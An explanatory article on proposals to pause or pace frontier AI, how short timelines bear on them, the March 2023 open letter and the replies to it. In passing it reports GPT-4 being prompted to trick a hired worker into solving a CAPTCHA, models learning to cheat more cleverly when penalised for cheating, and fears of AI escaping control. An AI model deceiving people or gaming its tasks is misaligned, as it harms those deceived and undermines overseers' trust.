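# Short AI timelines as an argument for pausing AI, and the reply that it is too late

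## What counts as a pause, and what counts as a short timeline?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to some of the work of building more capable AI, usually training models beyond a stated level. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hundreds of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Scientists, campaigners, politicians and some employees of AI companies have since asked for various kinds of halt. A common reason is that very powerful AI may be only a few years away. People in the field call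 such a forecast a short timeline.

Many opponents of a pause accept that timelines are short but use this to argue against pausing. They say that with so little time left, nobody could enforce a pause before it mattered, or rivals would use it to take the lead, or it would start after the decisive moment had passed.

Neither "pause" nor "short timeline" has a settled meaning. Proposals called pauses range from a six-week delay by one company to a worldwide halt, and forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different events.

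### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build one in roughly four stages. The first stage, pretraining, starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The developer runs the network over an enormous body of text and other data, changing the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives the model its basic abilities. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers measure its scale in training compute, the number of calculations it takes.

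The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the developer changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can repeat this many times on the same pretrained model, so the model can keep improving for some time without new pretraining.

Next, the company's own staff use the model, mainly to write code and run experiments for its successor. Outsiders see little of this stage. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the speed-up came from models the public could not use, three of which had finished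 training between July and October.

Release comes last, when customers get access. Running a finished model for users is called inference, and it competes with training for the same chips.

A pause can stop any of these stages. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restrictions on three of them at the company. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable, though safety and security work was exempt. It would also withhold some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. A critic noted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, at Tech Trenches, that two new Anthropic models had gone on sale three weeks before the announcement. UA.News reported that smaller experiments continue during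 the delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

The stage a pause covers matters because different dangers arise at different stages. Holding back a release keeps a model that is good at cyberattacks away from criminals, but it does nothing about the danger that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) puts first, which is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That work happens inside the company before release. Stopping only pretraining wouldn't halt it either.

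The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, tried to close these gaps with a single rule in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The government would require AI companies to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none for any kind of training. The group conceded that companies could still stockpile training data ahead of time, and that their engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

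### Four features of a proposal

Proposals to stop or slow AI differ in what they would restrict, whom they would bind, how long the restriction would last, and what would end it.

The 2023 letter had a narrow target. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Future of Life Institute was not asking for a ban on all AI research or a stop to the use of systems already on the market. In late 2025 the institute published a statement in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. This ban is defined by an outcome rather than an activity, which makes it harder to apply. A company can compare a planned training run with GPT-4, but it is much harder to say in advance which run would count as developing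 superintelligence.

A pause can bind one company, a group of companies, a country or everyone. *Coordinated pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a version for a group of developers, in which the pause begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's plan starts with Anthropic alone, extends to companies across the democracies, and ends with an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. That last step has four levels, the highest of which is a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (2026).

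In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted Amodei's worry about authoritarian states as being about a pause that binds America, or Anthropic, while China carries on. He wanted Amodei to state plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. An advocate's "yes" or an opponent's "no" to a pause conveys little unless they also say whom it would include.

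A pause can have a minimum length without a fixed end. Anthropic set a minimum length for its delay, but Amodei said he would extend it if the security work was not good enough by January, and the company alone judges whether it is. The Tech Trenches critic objected that nobody outside had seen the original start date or would see the new one. A pause with a fixed end date may end before anyone has solved the problem that prompted it, while one that lasts until a condition is met may go on for decades if the people who have to agree on the condition never do. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option uses a limit on risk instead of a date or condition. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it under a ceiling, for example a 1% chance per month of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity.

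These features distinguish four terms that people often use loosely. A pause is temporary. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose or back. A prohibition has no end date, and governments would lift it only if stated conditions were met. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

| Kind | Example | What stops | How long | Whom it binds | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
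| Pause | The open letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | The passing of the time |
| Moratorium | The first option of the AI Futures Project | All improvement of frontier models, including internal ones | A stopgap, with no set length | US frontier companies, by law | New rules under which training can resume |
| Prohibition | The Future of Life Institute statement of 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinite | Everyone | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
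| Pacing | The plan of Amodei | Nothing outright | No set length | Anthropic first, then others | Nothing stated; companies proceed as outside evaluators confirm their safeguards |

Pausing and pacing are closer than they look in the table. Under the AI Futures Project's second option, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, which would slow progress. Raising the 70% to 100% would turn the rule into a pause.

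Repeated short pauses can also amount to pacing, because a company that waits after every model slows down without halting. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day rule. The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter variant, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow companies most if AI were speeding up its own development. The group therefore hopes that people who doubt such a speed-up will accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

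### What a timeline forecast states

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. Stated properly, it assigns probabilities to a range of dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2040, leaving 25% for later dates and for never. The median of this forecast is the end of 2030, because the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never.

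A median of 2030 is therefore not a prediction that the event will happen in 2030. Forecasts with the same median can also have different spreads, so one forecaster could put a 1% chance on arrival by the end of 2027 and another could put 30% on it. Somebody deciding whether to pause next year has good reason to care more about that early probability than about the median.

Forecasters who share a method can still differ by years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Forecasts also come with conditions. When the group shortened its timelines in November 2026, it assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much, so a pause that delayed the milestone would not show that such a forecast had been wrong.

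Vague milestones cause more trouble than any of this. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines what would count as powerful AI and puts the chance of its arriving by then at about 6%.

### Which milestone?

Several of the milestones concern automating AI research. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, and repeats this definition in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its Superhuman AI Researcher can take over all of AI research. Either could exist while AI was still worse than people at many other kinds of work.

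Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, each better at the task than the last. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, described it in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) as asking an AI to create a better child, then asking the child to create its own, and so on.

The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) described three degrees of automation in AI development. In the first, which is already common, people set the goals and check the results while AI writes code and suggests improvements. In the second, AI runs a whole research cycle by itself, proposing ideas, testing them and planning the next test. Anthropic came near this with an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on safety research for five days, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. In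 the third, which is full automation, AI also evaluates the results, decides what to develop next and builds the improved system, which then repeats the process. @IT found no confirmation that anyone had reached the third degree.

When Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", he was describing a gradual process already under way. Others use the phrase only for the full loop. The two uses are compatible, since METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

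Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work, but definitions vary. The Indian Express described it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it also calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An AI could outperform the average person at most tasks years before it matched the best surgeon at diagnosis and the best lawyer at drafting.

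Superintelligence lies beyond both. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI, because they expect AI to be improving itself by then. In the AI 2027 scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) summarised it, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

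The point of no return differs from other milestones because it concerns what people can still do. In a November 2026 post on timelines, Mowshowitz defined it as the time when human decisions can, in practice, no longer change the outcome. He expects people to lose this ability gradually rather than at a single moment. The point of no return need not coincide with any particular level of AI ability or with a visible takeover. Even careful forecasters use such terms loosely. Lifland wrote that month that humanity "might no longer be in control" of its future within 3 to 12 months, and an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such words for human extinction and others for a slow loss of influence.

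Forecasts about the same year can also refer to different events. In November 2026, Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027. Mowshowitz, writing the same month, thought that milestone somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He separately warned that the point of no return might fall in the same year, which he called realistic but unlikely. On Lifland's median, a pause that began in January 2028 would probably come too late to prevent the automation of AI research, though on Mowshowitz's estimate it would probably still come before the point of no return.

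Forecasts in late 2026 differ widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most alarmed researchers see a real chance of disaster within months, while most people who work on AI safety put the extreme risks a few years off and many outsiders dispute the premises. Ramez Naam, one of the doubters, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI does far worse on real work than the short-timeline forecasts imply.

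## How does a short timeline become an argument for a pause?

Two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about a pause, because a date recommends nothing by itself. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, a plea to the people building frontier AI, supplied the other claims in a few lines. Time is short, he wrote, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably follow human goals. People who lose control of it may never get it back. A pause would give them time to find out whether the work can go on safely. Step by step, the argument has five premises:

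1. AI capable of catastrophic harm will arrive after a time T.
2. The methods that would make such AI safe, and the laws that would enforce them, need a time S.
3. S is longer than T.
4. Nobody could undo the harm afterwards.
5. A pause can start before T runs out, and people would make use of the extra time.

A timeline forecast supplies the first premise but only half of the third, because the claim that S is longer than T also requires an estimate of S. The forecast is irrelevant to the second and fourth premises, and to whether people would use the time well. It does affect whether a pause can start in time, but on that point a nearer date weakens the argument.

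The fourth premise is why S has to end before T does. Societies usually let a technology arrive before they finish writing the rules for it, then repair the damage as they go, which they can't do if the damage is permanent.

### What a pause does to the arrival date

A pause has a lead time, L, which runs from the decision to pause until the pause takes effect. L is short for a company that stops its own work and longer for a law or a treaty. Progress continues at full speed during that time.

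Suppose dangerous AI would arrive after time T without a stop, and governments impose a full stop that begins after time L and lasts for time D. If L is shorter than T, the stop begins before the work is complete, and the AI arrives at T + D. If L is longer than T, the AI arrives at T, before the stop begins.

A rule could instead slow progress to a fraction r of its normal speed. When the rule takes effect, after the lead time L, the remaining work would take T − L at normal speed. At the reduced speed it takes (T − L)/r, so the AI arrives at L + (T − L)/r. If T is 12 months, L is 6 months and r is one half, the remaining six months of work take twelve, and the AI arrives at month 18, a delay of six months. With a lead time of 11 months, the same rule would delay arrival by one month.

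Now suppose that safety methods and law need six years and a pause takes two years to arrange. If the dangerous AI is three years away, it will arrive three years before they are ready. A pause that begins at the end of year two would still start a year before the AI is due. If it lasts three years, the AI arrives at the end of year six, when the safety methods and law are ready. A slowdown starting at the same time would have to cut progress to a quarter of its speed to achieve the same delay.

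If safety work needs six years and a pause takes two years to start, an AI that is one year away will arrive five years before the safety work is done. Such a short timeline makes the case for a pause much stronger, but the pause would begin a year after the AI arrived, too late to make a difference.

With S fixed at six years and L at two, other arrival dates give these results:

| Arrival without a pause (T) | Safety shortfall (S − T) | Time to spare when the pause starts (T − L) | Speed that closes the gap without a full stop |
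|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | None | 5 years | Full speed |
| 5 years | 1 year | 3 years | Three quarters |
| 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | One quarter |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 6 months | One eighth |
| 1 year | 5 years | None; the pause starts a year late | None |

Shortening T by a year makes the necessary pause a year longer and leaves a year less to start it. The argument for a pause therefore works only when T lies between L, the time needed to arrange a pause, and S, the time needed to complete the safety work. Both sides can cite the same short forecast because advocates point to the longer pause needed and opponents to the shorter time left to start it. If L were longer than S, no arrival date would make a pause both necessary and possible.

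The model also gives a deadline for deciding, T − L from now. If T is three years and L is two, governments could debate for one year and still decide in time. But nobody knows T, so nobody knows when the deadline is.

### When progress speeds up

The formulas assume that AI approaches the dangerous level at a steady rate, which it won't do if it is helping to build its successors. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this case in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The main figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. The project estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control along the way. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the last model makes research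 ten times as fast as the first does with the same compute.

In this scenario AI reaches the halfway point at about month 15 and covers the second half in three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs. An observer at month 15 who extrapolated progress in a straight line would expect the second half to take another 15 months. A rule that needed six months to take effect would seem to leave plenty of time, but it would come into force three months after AI had completed the second half.

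Acceleration also means that a given pause delays arrival by less. One rule Gan tests cuts the share of compute going to capability research from 50% to 7.7%. At any given level of compute, that slows research to about two fifths of its speed. The simple formula, with no lead time, would move arrival from month 18 to about month 46. Gan's model moves it only to month 30, because the company's total compute keeps growing during the slowdown.

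A complete stop has the same problem. In Gan's equations, a company that stops for the first twelve months, keeps acquiring chips and then resumes at full speed reaches the end of the period only about five months late. The chips and methods that accumulate during a pause, known as a compute overhang, allow a jump in progress when it ends. A rule for the restart could prevent most of this jump. After a year's wait, a company could retrace its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the regulator could require it to spend the rest on safety.

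### How long does safety need?

Nobody has measured S, and estimates of it vary more than estimates of T. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something as final. Each further year of alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, solving the problem would take around 50 years. McAleese called the figures very uncertain.

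Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has proposed roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Gan's scenario assumes that a year can achieve far more. The AI Futures Project thinks that a regime of strict outside risk assessment could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. A year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point in McAleese's estimate and by 35 in Gan's scenario. This disagreement matters more to the case for a pause than a difference of a year or two in the arrival date.

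McAleese's figures also show that the simple model is too strict in assuming that the work has no benefit until S is reached. If risk falls a little each year, a two-year pause has some value even when the work needs fifty years.

Gan's paper shows how the feasibility of a pause can depend on S. Suppose a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times over the cap, so research has to halve its danger almost six times. With every chip assigned to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and S is at least 17.2 months. The regulator will tolerate a delay of one year, the time a rival would need to catch up, which makes 30 months available in all and is enough. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, S would be at least 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk cap and the one-year limit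 on delay.

Some people expect S to shrink as T does, because the AI that speeds up capability research could speed up safety research too. AI companies are relying on this. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, described the hope in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, as AI working out how to control superintelligence while AI progress is exploding. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarised, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they would keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. On this view, neither the third premise nor its denial has been proven. Someone who thinks the harm is permanent will want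 proof that S is short before going ahead.

The last premise, that people would use the time, depends on what kind of pause they choose. Gan assumes that safety knowledge would grow at half its usual speed under the AI Futures Project's customers-only rule, since companies would still learn something from watching their models in use. If companies instead moved their compute from capability research to safety, safety knowledge would grow at 2.16 times the usual speed. Putting every chip into safety would raise that only to 2.74 times, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

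A slowdown can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing during it. Gan finds that cutting research compute to 7.7% would in that case raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in operation for longer before the period ends.

### The claim that safety work needs frontier models

One objection is that safety methods are unfinished but a pause would not finish them, because researchers learn to control a system by experimenting on it, or on something very like it, and a pause would keep that system from existing. McAleese made a mild version of this point: researchers may learn little about the AI that eventually matters from experiments on the wrong kind of model, so safety research becomes more relevant as that AI gets nearer.

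In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) divides the future at the moment when AGI, which he does not define precisely, becomes ready to deploy. Until then, researchers can study only its forerunners, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Afterwards they can probe the real system and use it as an assistant. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about another year, at the earlier moderate rate for several years, and then very slowly. A month of waiting therefore improves safety most just after AGI exists and before its release. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

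Researchers could go on studying today's best systems during a pause in training, and they are far from solving those systems' problems. For example, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, pointed out that developers who penalise a model for cheating on its tasks sometimes teach it to cheat more cleverly. The objection that researchers need newer models has more force against a long pause than a short one, since they may eventually run out of things to learn from the old ones.

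Gan tested when it is better to wait for more capable models before pausing. In each test the company pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety, and only the starting date varies. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18-month period, it is still best to pause at the beginning, because early knowledge protects every later model. If half of early knowledge becomes useless as models advance, the best start moves to month 2, but the gain is negligible. Waiting is clearly better only when both happen. A pause starting in month 9 then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

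That three-point gain assumes the later pause happens. If the choice is between a certain pause now and a possible one in month 9, waiting is better only if the later pause is more than about 94% likely.

Christiano doubts that companies could carry out a pause at the last moment. He told Patel that if a company built very powerful AI and then tried to withhold it, there was a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the techniques behind it. He also doubted that companies would notice in time that things were going wrong. He wants them to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. In the terms of the model, Christiano would use the early months to shorten the lead time of a later pause. Bostrom's schedule needs that lead time to be close to zero at the most dangerous moment. It also assumes that AGI can sit safely inside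 a company while people study it, a situation that worries those who expect AI to slip out of control during development.

Another weakness of waiting is that models already in operation carry risk. In Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual level, each extra month of pause reduces the total risk until about month 16 and increases it after that. By then the company has a model that is already dangerous, and little AI development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

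### Why timelines do not settle who wants a pause

The argument requires T to be shorter than S, which can be true even when T is long. McAleese was writing in August 2022, when several of the forecasts in the paper put the median for human-level or transformative AI around 2040. If alignment needed 50 years of work, AI that arrived in 18 years would still be 32 years too early. A longer T also leaves more time for slow measures such as treaties. McAleese saw a reason to delay as long as the resulting cut in AI risk, about one percentage point a year, exceeded the risk from other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats add only about 0.0001% a year. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies could add far more, and if the total passed one percentage point a year, McAleese's reasoning would favour hurrying.

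Others argue for a pause by comparing how bad different mistakes would be, which doesn't require a timeline. The researcher Katja Grace argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping AI too much would be a very small mistake compared with stopping it too little. She also thinks humanity is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, since people would hardly forget about such a valuable technology.

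Bostrom rejects that asymmetry. He lists a temporary pause that hardens into a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong, and he measures the harm of waiting in lives lost. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from conditions that superintelligence might cure. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then building it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Someone who accepts this could expect superintelligence next year, believe that safety work is unfinished, and still oppose a long pause. Bostrom makes clear that the calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who gives them much weight will accept far less risk. Even for people now alive, the best choice in his models is to wait when the initial risk is high, usually for less than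 ten years.

Bostrom's list also includes a pause that comes too early. People might conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they needed it, which gives someone with a long timeline a reason to hold off. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median for full automation is 2040, thinks it is too early to pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debated Kokotajlo, who thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both thought that even a 20% chance justified a serious plan, probably including an international treaty. A treaty takes a long time to arrange, so if such AI does arrive before 2029, work on the treaty would have to start well before most people were convinced that they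 needed it.

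## What did the open letter of March 2023 ask for, and what followed?

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Somebody shared the text on social media before the institute meant to publish it, and by 29 March it was in the news. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. According to the institute's FAQ, the other signatories first saw the text when deciding whether to sign.

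### The demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute did not specify how quickly, or explain how anyone would verify the pause.

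The limit was hard to apply because a laboratory finds out how capable a model is only after training it. A few days later the institute suggested using training compute instead, since most researchers thought it a good guide to a model's power. Checking that limit would have required knowing how much compute each laboratory was using, but the institute had listed the tracking of large pools of compute among the things developers and policymakers should build during the pause. Nobody could have checked the pause properly until that tracking was in place.

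The letter also asked laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It asked researchers to focus on making existing systems more accurate and easier to understand. Developers were to help governments set up AI regulators, methods of marking AI-made images and text, certification of AI systems, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause. The institute conceded that this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that rival companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, and that the publicity would give politicians a reason to do the rest.

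The six-month pause was a minimum. In the letter, the institute also wrote that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. If that had been the condition for restarting, training could have stayed on hold for years.

### How much of the case rested on nearness

The letter claims that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" but contains no forecast. For this claim it cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers who saw early signs of AGI in the same model. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent reviews before training new systems and to limit the growth of compute. The institute replied that this point had arrived. Both the claim and the reply would be much less persuasive if human-level AI were decades away.

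Other passages do not depend on short timelines. The institute asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda or automate satisfying jobs, and GPT-4 was already good enough to raise both worries. It also described laboratories in an out-of-control race to build systems that their own makers could not understand, predict or reliably control, which would be a reason to slow down on any timeline. Its most alarming question, about non-human minds that might "eventually" replace humanity, gave no date.

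The institute stated its timeline two days after the letter became news. It assumed that AGI, which it defined as AI competitive with the best humans at almost any task, was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but it admitted that it might be wrong. For readers who thought AGI was hype, it gave examples of misuse. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also design new biochemical weapons. Testers had also prompted GPT-4 to trick a hired worker into solving a CAPTCHA.

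### The signatures

By 31 March the letter had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The total had passed 30,000 by September, and the institute's page has since shown 31,810. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims.

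Some early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that they included those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute said the letter had leaked before it was ready, which let people maliciously add others' names. It began checking new signatures and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Early totals are therefore unreliable, but the best-known signatories were real, and several later explained why they had signed.

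Critics also pointed to Musk's funding of the institute. The Musk Foundation gave it about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation the largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. Reuters at first called the foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor.

### The replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for two decades, explained in TIME on 29 March why he had not signed the letter. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he also thought the institute had understated the danger and asked for too little. His main concern was AI smarter than people, rather than human-competitive AI, and he thought a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. If anyone built such an AI under present conditions, he expected everyone on Earth to die.

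He objected that six months was too short for the safety work. AI research had needed more than 60 years to reach its 2023 level, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, or 30 years. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in his view nobody would survive the first serious failure of superhuman AI to learn from it. Like McAleese's guess of about 50 years, an estimate this long supports a halt even if AI timelines are long.

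Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the compute allowed for training, then lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. When some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, carried out despite the risk of nuclear retaliation. Unlike the institute, Yudkowsky specified how a pause would be checked and enforced, but his measures were so drastic that he did not expect any government to adopt them.

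Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. He complained that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with parts of it, and said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it, according to Business Insider. He also said that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company was instead building on GPT-4, which he thought raised safety issues the letter left out. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) took him to mean plugins, which connected the model to the internet and to other software. His criticism about the omitted safety issues was fair, since a pause on training bigger models would have left companies free to give existing ones new powers.

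In late May, Altman signed a different statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its single 22-word sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The statement did not ask for a pause, so company heads could agree that their products might be catastrophic without committing to stop developing them.

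Other critics doubted that a pause could work. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google that year to warn about the technology, thought the research would happen in China instead, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described it as a collective action problem, meaning that each company might prefer a general halt but none would gain by halting alone. The institute answered the worry about rivals by saying that the pause would bind only the largest projects and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

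Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, and LeCun argued against the pause in a joint online talk in April. They wanted governments to regulate AI products but not research. LeCun also denied that the danger was near. He argued that nobody yet had a design that might reach human-level intelligence, so it was too early to work out how to make such a system safe.

A fourth group objected to what the institute was afraid of. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which was the first source the institute cited. They replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They said that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and hid the people responsible for them. They blamed this exaggeration on longtermism, a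 philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future and that they called a dangerous ideology. They argued that the real harms were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data to build their products, synthetic media spread, and power collected in a few hands. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models.

They went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it covered propaganda and asked for liability, and they themselves agreed with its call to mark synthetic media. But they had a good point about the pause, which would have left existing systems in use and so done little about the harms those systems were already causing. For someone who thinks these are the harms that matter, a timeline of any length is no reason to pause.

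### The following year

No laboratory announced a pause in response. Altman told the US Senate on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said the company was "nowhere close" to it. OpenAI wasn't ready, because it was still looking for the new ideas it thought GPT-5 would need. Meanwhile, The Decoder expected Google to have Gemini, its most powerful system yet, later that year, and Google announced it in December.

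Outsiders had little way to check any of this. In February, Morgan Stanley analysts had concluded from Nvidia's chip sales that GPT-5's training had already begun, and Altman contradicted them two months later. If OpenAI had announced a pause that spring, the public would have had to rely on its word.

Musk had founded an AI company, X.AI, on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, he had also reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. X.AI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. In June Musk said that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to put his opinion on record, as Mollman reported. Wanting everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone is consistent, and it is the collective action problem that Pichai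 described. Still, the letter was easier to dismiss because its most famous signatory was entering the race it condemned.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, had not expected a halt either. He told The Guardian (2023) in September that the companies had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". His institute had foreseen this and asked governments to step in, but none imposed a moratorium. In March 2024 the institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up, with vast investments in the infrastructure for training larger models.

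### Would six months have changed anything?

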